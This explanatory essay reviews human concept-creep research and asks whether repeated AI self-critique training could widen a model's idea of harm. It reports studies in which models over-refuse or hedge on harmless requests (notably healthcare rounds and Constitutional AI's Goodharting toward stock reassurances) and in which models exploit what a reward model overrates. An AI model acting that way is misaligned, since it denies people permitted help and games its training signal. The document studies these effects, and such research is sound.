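*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) also found that feedback made a difference, this time when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 participants missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Without feedback, another 98 participants showed no reliable change in misses when Ts were rare, but they more often reported a T that was not there. So people don't always widen a category when examples become rare, and regular correction can prevent or reverse the effect. Everyday use of a word like "bullying" is closer to the condition without feedback, since speakers seldom learn that they have applied it wrongly.

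The effect also varies with age. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the dots and ethics experiments with 60 younger adults (average age about 22) and 60 older adults (about 70). The older group was less susceptible in both experiments. Levari co-authored both this study and the one on feedback, so Cox's result is useful as independent support.

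In 2022, Devine and colleagues reported that young women who saw more and more pictures of thin bodies became more likely to judge in-between bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, ran the study again in 2024 with 201 women and failed to replicate the result. The key coefficient was 0.53, which was not statistically significant, compared with 3.85 in the original study of 419 women.

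Clearer Thinking attributes the failed replication mainly to a flaw it copied from the original design. The experiment treated bodies with a body mass index (BMI) above 19.8 as overweight, which is a very low threshold. The judgements most open to change involved bodies with a BMI of roughly 23 to 32, and women in the changing condition saw few of these. Clearer Thinking therefore doesn't regard its result as strong evidence against the effect. But an insensitive design would normally produce a wide margin of error, and the replication's 95% confidence interval (−0.38 to 1.43) lies entirely below the original one (3.10 to 4.61). Even if the effect is real, the original estimate was probably too high.

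Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), doubt that the effect is universal. They cite research in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and suggest it may depend on what people learn from their culture. The findings for men are more mixed than this implies, since young men's judgements shifted when muscular bodies became more common but not when thin ones did. This still fits the idea that learned expectations matter.

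### Why the boundary moves

Several explanations start from the idea that people judge a case by comparing it with others they have seen recently. According to range-frequency theory, developed by the psychologist Allen Parducci, a judgement combines the case's position between the lowest and highest values in view (its range position) with the share of recent cases that it exceeds (its rank).

A dot that is 45% of the way from the purplest shade to the bluest is bluer than about 45% of the dots when the two halves of the spectrum are equally common. If 94% of the dots come from the purple half, it is bluer than about 85% of them, although its position in the range is still 45%. If position and rank count equally, the dot's overall score rises from 45 to 65, which could be enough for someone to call it blue.

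The theory also predicts that the effect will cancel out if the few remaining blue dots include much bluer ones than before. The ambiguous dot then falls lower in the range, which offsets its higher rank. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tried this kind of change in 2022 and found that it reduced or eliminated the shift.

Robert Wilson, a psychologist who also worked on the study of older adults, proposed a model in 2018 that follows the influence of earlier trials. As Devine and colleagues describe it, the probability p of answering "blue" (or "unethical") is

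p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁f + β₂F + β₃C)))

Here f is the current case, F is a weighted sum of past cases, and C is a weighted sum of the person's past answers. Both sums give recent trials the most weight. The β values measure the person's general bias and the strength of each influence. People judge each case by contrast with past ones, so a run of purple dots makes the next dot seem bluer. They also tend to repeat their past answers, which has the opposite effect. When blue dots become rare, the category widens if the contrast effect is stronger than the tendency to repeat "not blue". Devine and colleagues fitted this model to their data and found that older adults repeated their answers more, which may partly explain why their judgements shifted less.

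Another possibility is that people expect to use both answers about equally often. The monitoring of answers that Lyu and colleagues describe would lead people to balance them, whether or not they were aware of it. But the Harvard students whom Levari and colleagues warned about the decline had no reason to expect an equal split, and their judgements shifted anyway. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) also reports a change that an urge to balance two answers can't explain. In one of its experiments, participants rated how similar colours were without sorting them into categories, and their ratings still depended on whether the colours came equally from both categories or 90% from one.

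The same work found that range-frequency theory could predict the size and timing of the colour shift, but so could a rival theory in which people keep adjusting their threshold from trial to trial, so the existing experiments don't show which mechanism is responsible. They do suggest that not every system that learns from a changing mix will behave as people do. Models that learn by minimising errors usually come to favour the more common category, as did a small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained.

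Levari and colleagues present their effect as a possible cause of concept creep. They argue that people who reduce a social problem may not notice their success, because they judge each new case against the milder cases that remain. This is plausible for someone who handles cases every day, such as a member of an ethics board. It is harder to apply to a whole language community over several decades, because the laboratory shift develops within a single session. Albrecht and Spektor note that it is unclear whether the experience changes a category permanently or affects judgements only while the unusual mix of cases lasts.

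Concept creep also outlasts the people who started it. A child who learns the word "bullying" today may learn from the start that it covers messages sent by phone. For the laboratory effect to cause lasting change in a language, people would have to pass on their shifted judgements, for example through definitions, school policies or conversation. None of these experiments tested whether people do this.

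### The Harm Concept Breadth Scale

Differences in how broadly people define harm may offer clues about how concepts spread through a community. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) presents a scale to measure these differences. McGrath and Haslam started with 66 vignettes about bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, covering both horizontal and vertical expansion, and kept the ten for each concept that worked best together. In one vignette about prejudice, a woman in a shopping mall near closing time sees two African American men approaching and clutches her purse without realising it. In one about trauma, a fifteen-year-old struggles to make friends after his family moves to another state.

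Participants rate how far they agree that each of the 40 vignettes is an example of the concept, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Their breadth score is the average of these ratings. McGrath and Haslam developed the scale with 350 American online workers, then tested it on another 301 and on 339 psychology undergraduates in Australia. The average score was between 4.1 and 4.3 in every sample.

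The scale's items ranked people fairly consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.87 and 0.90. It was high partly because the scale is long, as the average correlation between two items was below 0.2. People with a broad concept of bullying also tended to have a broad concept of prejudice (correlations of about 0.5) and, less strongly, of mental disorder (0.2 to 0.3). McGrath and Haslam infer that a general breadth of harm concepts underlies all four concepts, but their statistical model of this fell short of the usual standard on two of the four measures of fit they reported.

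Among the American adults in the second sample, people with broader concepts of harm tended to judge right and wrong by whether someone suffers (a correlation of 0.44) and to hold liberal political views (0.40). The correlation with liberalism was much weaker among the Australian students, at 0.16. Women had slightly broader concepts than men in both samples. Students with broader concepts also tended to be slightly more sympathetic to others and slightly more prone to feeling anxious or distressed, but they were no better at taking another person's perspective.

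A high score could reflect a habit of agreeing, since agreement always counts as breadth. McGrath and Haslam partly addressed this by asking participants about borderline members of ordinary categories, such as whether yeast is an animal or chess is a sport. People who said yes to more of these questions had slightly broader harm concepts in the American sample (0.22) but slightly narrower ones in the Australian sample (−0.12). Breadth about harm therefore seems to be more than a general willingness to say yes. The overall score doesn't distinguish horizontal from vertical breadth, because it averages over vignettes of both kinds.

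McGrath and Haslam expected older people to have narrower concepts because they would have learned the words before the meanings expanded. They found no significant correlation between age and concept breadth among the American adults (−0.10). Concept creep could still have occurred, because older people may have updated their concepts along with everyone else. McGrath and Haslam also suspect that older people who do paid tasks online are unusual for their age. Researchers can't separate these possibilities with a survey taken at one time. To measure change, they would have to give the same vignettes to comparable groups years apart.

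## How repeated self-critique could widen what counts as harm, in theory

In lab experiments, people widened a category when clear examples of it became rare and nobody corrected their answers. Self-critique can put a model in a similar position, because it removes the worst answers and no human checks each verdict. Training also has features that those experiments lacked, such as an instruction to find fault with every answer. Some of these features could widen a model's working idea of harm, while others would produce more objections or refusals without changing that idea.

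### Instructions to find fault

Several of the critique instructions Bai and colleagues wrote assume that the answer was harmful. One tells the model to "identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful". A model that follows this literally can't report that the answer was fine. Four of the instructions ask for the model's strongest argument that the answer was at fault or could be improved. Others ask open questions, such as whether the answer contains anything unsuitable for young children. None asks whether the answer was needlessly cautious.

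In one of their published examples, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gave some tips. After the first critique, it advised against theft and suggested food banks instead. The model called this new answer "perfect" in its second critique, but the procedure always ran four times, so it had to critique the answer twice more. It wrote in the third critique that the answer should discourage theft more strongly, and in the fourth that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The final version no longer mentioned the law.

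The critiques moved from objecting to helping a thief to objecting to frightening a child, but this doesn't show that the model's idea of harm had crept, because its weights never changed and the instructions varied from one pass to the next. The example shows that a model told to find faults will produce them. Itsiterated critiques would lead to broadening only if training on such material made a later model object to the same answers when asked neutrally whether they were harmful. Bai and colleagues trained their model on the revised answers but not the critiques, so it learned what to write without learning the stated reasons.

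### Judging answers against each other

The judge model in Constitutional AI compares two answers and cannot label both harmless. Suppose one answer recommends a sharp knife for slicing tomatoes, and the other does the same but adds a warning about cuts. The judge may prefer the answer with the warning, which would teach the preference model to score warnings higher.

Bai and colleagues reduced this problem by recording the judge's probabilities instead of only its choice, so a judge that rated two answers equally could give each about 50%. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because models trained without this limit learned to give more extreme responses.

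Comparison can also cause vertical creep by lowering the severity at which an answer counts as harmful over successive training rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the severity of a model's answers runs evenly from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful), and in each round a critic removes the worst fifth of what remains. After one round, nothing above 0.80 is left. The critic then removes the worst fifth of the range from 0 to 0.80, which lowers the boundary to 0.64. An answer with a severity of 0.50 passes three rounds and is removed in the fourth, although the answer has not changed.

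A critic with a fixed standard of 0.80 would remove the same answers in the first round and find nothing to remove afterwards. A third critic might give equal weight to the fixed standard and to the comparison with what remains. If b(n) is its boundary after n rounds, then

b(n+1) = 0.4 + 0.4 b(n), with b(0) = 1

| Round | Removes the worst fifth | Fixed standard | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
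| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Even a small constant weight on a fixed standard keeps the boundary from falling to zero, but it may still allow a lot of creep. With a weight of one tenth, the boundary would level off at about 0.29.

The example assumes that the answers the critic removes never come back, but they can if developers keep using prompts that provoke serious harm. Bai and colleagues had 42,496 human-written prompts of this kind and generated another 140,335. If prompts like these produced very harmful answers in every round, the worst fifth would stay near the top of the scale and the boundary would barely move.

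The example also assumes that the new standard of comparison carries over from one round to the next. People judging a series of faces remember the recent ones, but a model that judges each answer in a fresh conversation can compare it only with other answers in the same prompt, unless its weights have been updated to reflect what a typical answer now looks like.

### More kinds of harm, more false alarms

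Horizontal creep can increase objections even if the critic never becomes stricter about any one kind of harm. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a critic checks each answer for m kinds of harm and wrongly objects to a harmless answer with probability f on each check. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one objection is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If a critic has a 2% false alarm rate for each kind of harm, it flags 18% of harmless answers when it checks for 10 kinds and 33% when it checks for 20. Adding reputational harm to the list, for example, gives every harmless answer one more chance to be wrongly flagged. This is horizontal creep if the model starts looking for the new kind of harm unprompted and a change of policy if a developer adds it to the instructions, but false alarms increase by the same amount in both cases.

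Independence is a strong assumption. If every check wrongly objected to the same 2% of harmless answers, the total would stay at 2% however long the list became. The total also depends on how many checks are applied to each answer. Bai and colleagues drew four instructions per prompt, so with an independent 2% error rate for each draw, about 8% of harmless answers would receive at least one objection, whether the full list had 16 entries or 60.

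Repeating the critique has the same effect as using a longer list. A critic that wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers on each pass will flag 34% of them at least once in four independent passes, even if its concept of harm stays the same. The total number of flagged answers is therefore poor evidence of creep. The share flagged on each pass, measured on a fixed set of answers, is more informative.

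### Labels from an earlier model

A false alarm has lasting effects if it becomes a training label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as using a model's estimate in place of the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another, so any bias or overconfidence in that model can distort what the next model learns. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human feedback, often described as "high-noise, low-bias", with AI feedback, which is "low-noise, high-bias".

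Crowdworkers can share a bias and pass it on to a model. In Anthropic's earlier work, they rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant learned to give them. When crowdworkers disagree, though, their biases partly cancel out. If a hundred of them label jokes about death, some will object and others will not. A judge model biased against such jokes may label nearly all of them harmful, and the next model trained on those labels would then learn a clear rule against them.

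Repeatedly training a model on inherited labels widens the concept of harm only if the errors lean toward labeling harmless content as harmful. A model that copied its judge's boundary exactly would leave it unchanged, however many times developers repeated the process. An instruction to find fault could bias the errors this way, because it pushes the critic to add objections and does little to make it withdraw any. Training on the resulting labels would then carry each round's false alarms into the next round, which could add more.

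*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) warns of a related spiral. A model learns to exploit whatever its reward model overrates, and developers then retrain the reward model on the model's own outputs. If the reward model overrated warnings, the model would add more of them, and an answer without a warning might start to look careless. Bai and colleagues hoped to keep updating the preference model with new AI feedback so that it matched the chat model's current answers, a design that would make such a spiral possible.

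A model may also have a broad idea of harm before any self-critique begins. The judge in Constitutional AI was usually a pretrained model, which had learned from human writing how people use words like "abuse" and "harassment". If those words had already broadened, the model would have learned the broader meanings, and human labels could also pass them on. This would explain where the boundary of harm starts but not why it moves from one round to the next. The idea of harm could still broaden across generations of models if each one learned from newer text in which the words had broadened further.

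### When refusing costs nothing

Suppose a model's reward is the negative of the harm its answer might cause. A useful answer about cleaning with bleach carries a small risk and scores −0.01, while a refusal scores 0. The model will learn to refuse, even if its judge rates the useful answer as almost harmless. If the reward added 0.10 for helpfulness, the useful answer would score 0.09 and the model would learn to give it. Over-refusal can therefore grow because the reward gives too little weight to helpfulness, with no change in the idea of harm. If this were the usual reason, the claim that a broader idea of harm causes over-refusal would be wrong.

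Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this type of failure "criterion bleeding". A model satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing valid requests to get a high safety score.

Constitutional AI did reward helpfulness. Its preference model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. But the harmlessness comparisons used a separate set of prompts, meant to provoke harmful responses. A harmless request that resembles those prompts falls between the two sets, and it isn't obvious whether the model would favor the more helpful response or the more harmless one.

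### What holds the boundary in place

Training on human helpfulness labels discourages refusal, but the labels don't show where harm begins. Developers can also discourage overreaction through the judge's instructions. In one principle, Bai and colleagues instructed the judge to choose the less harmful answer but avoid answers that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". From reading samples, they thought this kind of rewording improved the model's behaviour, but they did not measure the effect.

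Freezing the judge is a more direct way to stop its standard from drifting. But *EvoRS* (2026) argues that a fixed reward system eventually becomes insufficient as the model improves, and must evolve along with it.

*J-Zero* (2026) tested a system that retrains its judge to suit the latest version of the model. It does this because a strong model rarely produces an obviously bad response, so comparisons between clearly good and clearly bad answers become less informative. This resembles the condition under which people widened their categories. Yet the judge's accuracy on the safety portion of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose only 0.10 percentage points from 98.69%. Its average accuracy over four subjects rose from 92.61% to 93.95%.

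This is some evidence that a judge can adapt without losing its standard, but it is weak evidence about vertical creep. A reward model's accuracy depends on whether it scores the better answer above the worse one, so a judge that scored both answers as more harmful than before could still rank them correctly.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* proposes a compromise between freezing the preference model that acts as judge and letting it drift. The preference model changes more slowly than the chat model and freezes once its total change reaches a set limit, after which only the chat model keeps learning. Mixing a constant share of real data into the training set, a common safeguard, doesn't replace this limit because it keeps the model from degrading on its own outputs but doesn't stop the preference model from drifting.

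*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that checking whether each new version improves on the last can fail to catch drift. It considers programs that replace themselves whenever the replacement completes more tasks within a time limit. Each replacement can complete more tasks within the limit but fewer with unlimited time. The loss shows up only in tests with a longer limit.

The proof is about abstract programs, but the same thing could happen if developers tested a model for harmful answers and never checked whether it had become less helpful. Small shifts can also add up. In the vertical example, the boundary moves by only 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10 after the first round, but together these shifts nearly halve the original standard. Developers would see this more clearly if they compared each version with the first rather than with the one before it.

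### A proof that self-rewarding training converges

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a model that trains on its own judgements can settle down instead of degenerating. This might seem to rule out runaway creep, but the "judgement" in their proof is not about harm. The reward for a response y to a prompt x in round t is

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

where π_t(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives that response. The model is therefore rewarded for saying what it was already likely to say.

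The proof tracks a quantity κ, which is the average over all prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that response always has a probability of one quarter, κ is 4, and if the model is always certain, κ is 1. Fu and colleagues show that after T rounds

κ_T ≤ U + q^T (κ_0 − U)

Here U is a stable level, κ_0 is the starting value and q is a number below 1, so the effect of a poor starting value shrinks by a constant factor each round. More samples per round make q smaller.

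The model becomes confident in the responses it prefers, but those responses need not be correct, helpful or harmless. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". A model that was completely confident in refusing every question about kitchen knives would meet their definition of success.

In its ideal form, each update in this kind of training raises every probability to some power greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and the model has only two possible replies to a prompt, a refusal with a probability of 60% and an answer with 40%. Over three rounds, the chance of refusal rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. If it had started at 40%, it would have fallen to 4%. The training makes the likelier reply even more likely, but a chance of exactly 50% stays at 50%. Total refusals could therefore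 rise or fall, depending on how many prompts start on each side of 50%.

The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. One is that training can reach the ideal updated model. Another is that the most likely response to every prompt keeps at least some minimum probability c in every round, and a third is that it always stays more likely than the second most likely response by a fixed margin. The last two assume some of the stability that a reader might hope the proof would establish.

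They are also hard to satisfy for long answers. If a model writes 200 words and gives each one a probability of 90%, the whole answer's probability is less than one in a billion. The error bound grows as c shrinks, so at that level it would take more than a billion samples per round to guarantee much, ignoring constants. Other convergence proofs use a separate set of preferences. The ones that *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* builds on exclude creep because, according to the paper, they assume that those preferences never change.

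### Fixed words and changing interpretations

A model's interpretation of a written constitution could change even if no one edits the text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could interpret a rule like "minimize harm" narrowly, as covering only physical harm, or broadly, as including emotional and reputational harm. Courts limit such variation through precedent and appeals, which have no counterpart in the training process.

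In a study by He and colleagues, five open models applied 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's constitution, to real conversations. The researchers selected conversations in which a model reached opposite verdicts when told to read a rule narrowly or broadly, then checked which verdict it reached without either instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards broad readings, but most leaned towards narrow ones on the rule about avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism and other forms of harm. A general preference for broad readings therefore doesn't imply a broad idea of harm. The study shows that the wording of the rules leaves room for the boundary of harm to move, but it compared different models at one time, so it doesn't show that training moves that boundary.

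Shan and Shao describe how the meaning of a criterion might shift during training, which they call semantic drift. As the model's answers change, the judge applies the same criterion in a new context. The model may also learn to satisfy the letter of a criterion but not its purpose, and developers may update the judge. As direct evidence for the effect of changing answers, Shan and Shao cite a system whose criteria went from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specifying the correct answer, 144. But there the wording of the criteria changed, and the criteria became narrower. Shan and Shao class semantic drift as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

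They propose measuring drift by scoring a frozen set of answers in every round and calculating

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original ones

Measuring drift by the correlation between a judge's earlier and later scores could detect horizontal creep, because a judge that began to penalise a new kind of harm would change the order of the scores. But it can miss vertical creep completely. Suppose a judge gives three answers harm scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and later gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the number of answers counted as harmful rises from one to two, but the correlation is perfect and the measured drift is zero. A developer would also need to track the share of answers above the cut-off.

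Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) take the argument further in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They say that a constitution stabilises the content of a model's training but does not guarantee that the model will keep representing and applying the constitution's principles in the same way after it changes. They are concerned with agents that can alter how they learn. The worry applies less strongly to ordinary self-critique training, because the developer chooses the learning method.

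Their experiment used a small artificial classification task. The same corrective lesson improved accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in a model whose training stopped early and by 0.44 points in one that trained for longer. The reported margins of error were several times larger than this 0.06-point difference. The argument that words don't determine how they are applied is sound, but the experiment adds little support for the idea that extra training makes a model apply them differently.

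### Human causes and their counterparts

Some proposed causes of concept creep in people have a plausible counterpart in model training, while others have none.

| Cause in people | Counterpart in a model |
|---|---|
| Serious harm becomes rarer | Partial: the worst answers become rarer, but the judge must compare answers or learn from the new mix |
| Children learn the broader meaning from adults | Close: a new model learns from an earlier model's labels |
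| A new phenomenon needs a name | Partial: a model may extend an old rule to a new kind of request |
| Frequent use broadens a word | Possible: training on many critiques might loosen the model's use of "harmful" |
| Advocates stretch a concept on purpose | None in the model, though people can do this when they write its principles |
| A culture becomes more sensitive to harm | None in the training loop, though a model can absorb the result from text |

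The inheritance of labels also resembles a feedback loop that some psychologists suspect in mental health. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes the hypothesis that high estimates of mental disorder lead to awareness campaigns, which encourage people to interpret adversity as disorder and so raise the estimates further. A similar loop could arise if a judge flagged many answers as harmful, developers responded with more harmlessness training, and the next judge flagged even more. Both loops depend on people treating a rising count as a sign that the problem is getting worse.

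Some causes of human concept creep involve people's values and purposes, and these have no counterpart in model training. McGrath and Haslam describe two popular accounts of why Western societies pay more attention to harm. One is that people have come to care about suffering they used to ignore, and the other is that they have become fragile and over-sensitive. Neither explains why a training loop would widen a category. A model prompted to make the strongest case against an answer may write like an advocate, but only because a developer requested it.

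The usual explanations of concept creep leave out instructions to find fault and rewards that do not penalise refusal, but both have parallels in human institutions. An official who is blamed for accidents but never for delays has a reason to reject doubtful applications, whatever he thinks of the risk. His behaviour resembles over-refusal in a model, but it does not require a broader idea of harm.

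A model's concept of harm is also easier to narrow than a society's. Xiao and colleagues note that a concept could in theory narrow vertically, by excluding milder cases. A society can't easily make this happen, but a developer can change a principle, penalize refusal more or go back to an earlier judge. A developer that has kept the first judge's weights can also score today's answers by the original standard, while psychologists can't have readers from 1970 judge today's cases.

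## Experiments in which models critique and revise themselves

Several research groups have built loops in which a model criticises its own or another model's answers, and have measured what changes. Most of these loops only revise text. To show an idea of harm broadening over training rounds, researchers must also update the model's weights more than once and then test how the updated model judges harm.

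### Scores and critiques in Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a model critique and revise each of its answers four times. They had trained the model only to be helpful, so it complied with many harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers, and scored the original answers and the revisions with a preference model trained on human comparisons.

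Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. Bai and colleagues read samples and judged that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements. They also warned that the preference model is less reliable at high scores, which the later revisions tend to receive. The drop in helpfulness is weak evidence of over-refusal, because a model should be less helpful to someone who wants tips on shoplifting.

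The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Bai and colleagues also tried asking directly for a rewrite, without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but large ones did about as well. In large models, the request to remove harmful content may therefore account for most of the reduction in harm, and an exaggerated critique may have had little effect on the next model's training text. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, though many of the 16 in the constitution were similar to one another.

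Clearer signs of excess appeared in the second stage, reinforcement learning against a preference model. Overtrained models became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases to most of their answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then assured the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues attribute this to Goodharting, in which a model raises its score by exaggerating whatever the preference model rewards. Goodharting can happen without a broader idea of harm. In this example, the question was sensitive by any standard, and the model added a reassurance that the answer did not need.

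"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. It also drew a principle at random for each comparison, which made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout. When the AI judge compared responses without reasoning first, training the preference model on the judge's probabilities worked much better than training on all-or-nothing choices. When the judge reasoned step by step, limiting its probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60%, the range the paper adopted, helped more.

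### Less evasiveness with self-critique

The same experiment provides evidence against the idea that self-critique leads to over-refusal. Bai and colleagues found that the final model was "virtually never evasive". It usually discussed sensitive questions and explained any objections. They suspected that a comparison model, trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm, had grown more evasive.

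They based this suspicion on ratings from crowdworkers, who compared pairs of answers from different models and were told to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. Late in training, the human-feedback model's harmlessness rating began to fall. But the same model became steadily less harmful on a separate measure, which predicted how harmful people would find each conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. Growing evasiveness would explain both results, since a canned refusal is harmless but loses to a harmless answer that engages with the question.

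This does not show that AI feedback is less prone to evasiveness than human feedback, because the crowdworkers and the AI judge followed different instructions. The crowdworkers only had to choose the more harmless answer, while the AI judge was also given some principles against overreacting. Crowdworkers with similar guidance might have produced a less evasive model.

Evasiveness is also different from over-refusal. A model that explains at length why it will not help someone kill a Python process is refusing a harmless request without being evasive. Bai and colleagues looked for evasiveness mainly in answers to red-team prompts, where declining is often correct. Their finding is some evidence against the worry that self-critique produces a model that shuts down conversations, but it does not show how often the model refused acceptable requests.

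The experiment also can't show whether the idea of harm drifted. Bai and colleagues completed a single training round with a fixed preference model, and another fixed model scored the four revisions. Because each model applied the same standard throughout, changes in its scores reflect changes in the responses. Testing for drift would have required giving the finished model the same pairs of answers as the original judge and comparing their verdicts.

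### Five training rounds in healthcare

In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training five times. They used CARES, a set of more than 18,000 artificial medical prompts graded for harm from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe). The harmless prompts include a question about what doctors consider when they refer a patient to a specialist, while those graded 2 include one about how a doctor could falsify records to justify unnecessary prescriptions.

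In each round, a model answered the training prompts, and a judge model labelled each answer as acceptance, caution or refusal. Only acceptance counted as right for prompts graded harmless, caution or refusal for those graded mildly harmful, and only refusal for those graded severely harmful. Nghiem and colleagues then trained the model in two steps, first on single answers marked good or bad and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They carried forward whichever of the two resulting versions scored better on 1,000 separate prompts, weighting overall safety at 60% and acceptance of harmless requests at 40%.

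In the main experiment, four small open models judged their own answers. As a check, Nghiem and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They had found that its labels agreed well with their own on a sample of 200. The table shows the results based on GPT-4o-mini's labels for the version that won each round. The safety score is the average credit over all prompts, where 1 is perfect.

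| Model | Harmless prompts met with caution or refusal, rounds 1 to 5 | Safety score, round 1 and round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 19%, 11%, 7%, 12%, 22% | 0.67, 0.81 |
| Llama-8B | 19%, 19%, 17%, 25%, 28% | 0.70, 0.74 |
| Meditron-8B | 81%, 78%, 55%, 57%, 53% | 0.78, 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 17%, 14%, 17%, 22%, 18% | 0.59, 0.62 |

These percentages overstate how often the models refused harmless questions, because they include cautious but helpful answers. They also show no common trend. Llama-8B's percentage rose, Mistral-7B's ended about where it began, and Llama-3B's fell for three rounds and then rose.

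Meditron-8B, a version of Llama-8B with extra medical training, changed most. It met 17% of harmless test prompts with caution or refusal before the experiment, and 79% after one round of training. That round also raised its safety score by 42%, the largest safety gain in the study. Nghiem and colleagues describe the model's refusals as escalating, but their figures show refusals falling after the first round.

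Safety gains didn't always bring this much extra caution on harmless prompts. The safety score combines harmful and harmless prompts, but the two parts can be estimated separately because about 22% of the CARES training prompts are harmless. Llama-3B's estimated score on harmful prompts rose from roughly 0.63 in the first round to 0.82 in the fifth, while its caution and refusals on harmless prompts rose by only three percentage points.

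A broader idea of harm in the judge cannot explain these changes, because the harm grades came from the dataset and stayed the same. The judge decided only whether an answer accepted, hedged or refused, and it could be badly wrong about that. From the third round onwards, Llama-8B labelled between 70% and 76% of its own answers to harmless prompts as cautious or refusing, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 17% to 28% of them that way. Training on Llama-8B's labels would have penalised many direct answers, which may be why its actual refusals increased.

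Errors in the other direction can have a similar effect. Nghiem and colleagues repeated the experiment on Meditron with two outside judges that stayed the same in every round: the original Llama-3B and a copy trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's labels. In the fifth round, the trained copy labelled responses to 9% of harmless prompts as cautious or refusing. GPT-4o-mini labelled 46% that way, up from 32% in the first round. When a judge mislabels a refusal as an acceptance, the refusal is scored as an acceptance, so training does not discourage the model from refusing.

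With the original Llama-3B as judge, Meditron responded to between 18% and 21% of harmless prompts with caution or refusal throughout training. After five rounds, the rate for the same starting model was 21%, 46% or 53%, depending on the judge. Over-refusal can therefore grow across training rounds while the judge and the definition of harm stay fixed. This makes a rise in over-refusal weaker evidence of concept creep, although Meditron may also have come to classify more requests as harmful, which Nghiem and colleagues did not test.

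### A judge that cannot see the instructions

Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often wrong but revisions still improved the responses. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows that the result can be worse when the critic lacks information. It uses IFEval, a benchmark in which each prompt sets constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. The task had nothing to do with harm, which made it possible to tell right objections from wrong ones.

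Two open models wrote answers, a judge model reported faults, and the original models revised their answers in response. The judge saw either the answer alone (uninformed) or the answer and the instruction (informed). If a user asks for a reply entirely in lower case, the uninformed judge may object to the missing capital letters, and the original model will then restore them and break the constraint.

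Over three passes on 300 answers, the uninformed judge's feedback lowered the share of constraints satisfied from 0.851 to 0.731, then 0.706, then 0.683. With the informed judge, the share levelled off after gains of 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 percentage points. A model told to revise without any report of faults ended at 0.899, so the uninformed judge's feedback was worse than no feedback.

In a larger, single-pass run of 1,080 answers, the uninformed judge's reports led the models to fix 90 broken constraints and break 331 that they had satisfied. With no report, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Kumar and colleagues traced 185 of the 331 breaks to false complaints about those constraints. The other 146 were side effects of changes made for other reasons.

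They describe the loss as compounding from pass to pass. The total loss did grow with each pass, but the first lowered the share by 12 percentage points and the next two by only 2.5 and 2.3. More importantly for concept creep, the judge's weights and instructions stayed the same throughout. The answers kept getting worse because each pass added new mistakes to the old ones, without any change in the judge's standard. If a model repeatedly critiqued and revised its answers for harm, and they grew more timid each time, the explanation could be the same.

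Even a judge with access to the instruction often criticized answers over constraints they had satisfied. It did so for 55% of those constraints when Kumar and colleagues asked whether an answer was good, and for 41% when they asked whether it met every constraint. This suggests that a critic given a specific rule might raise fewer false alarms than one asked in general terms whether anything is harmful. But the narrower question did not improve the revised answers overall.

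Acting only on the most severe complaint helped more, reducing the loss caused by the uninformed judge from 10.1 percentage points to 3.8. A harm critic could follow a similar rule and ignore trivial objections, which would limit the practical effect of vertical creep even if the critic's idea of harm had widened.

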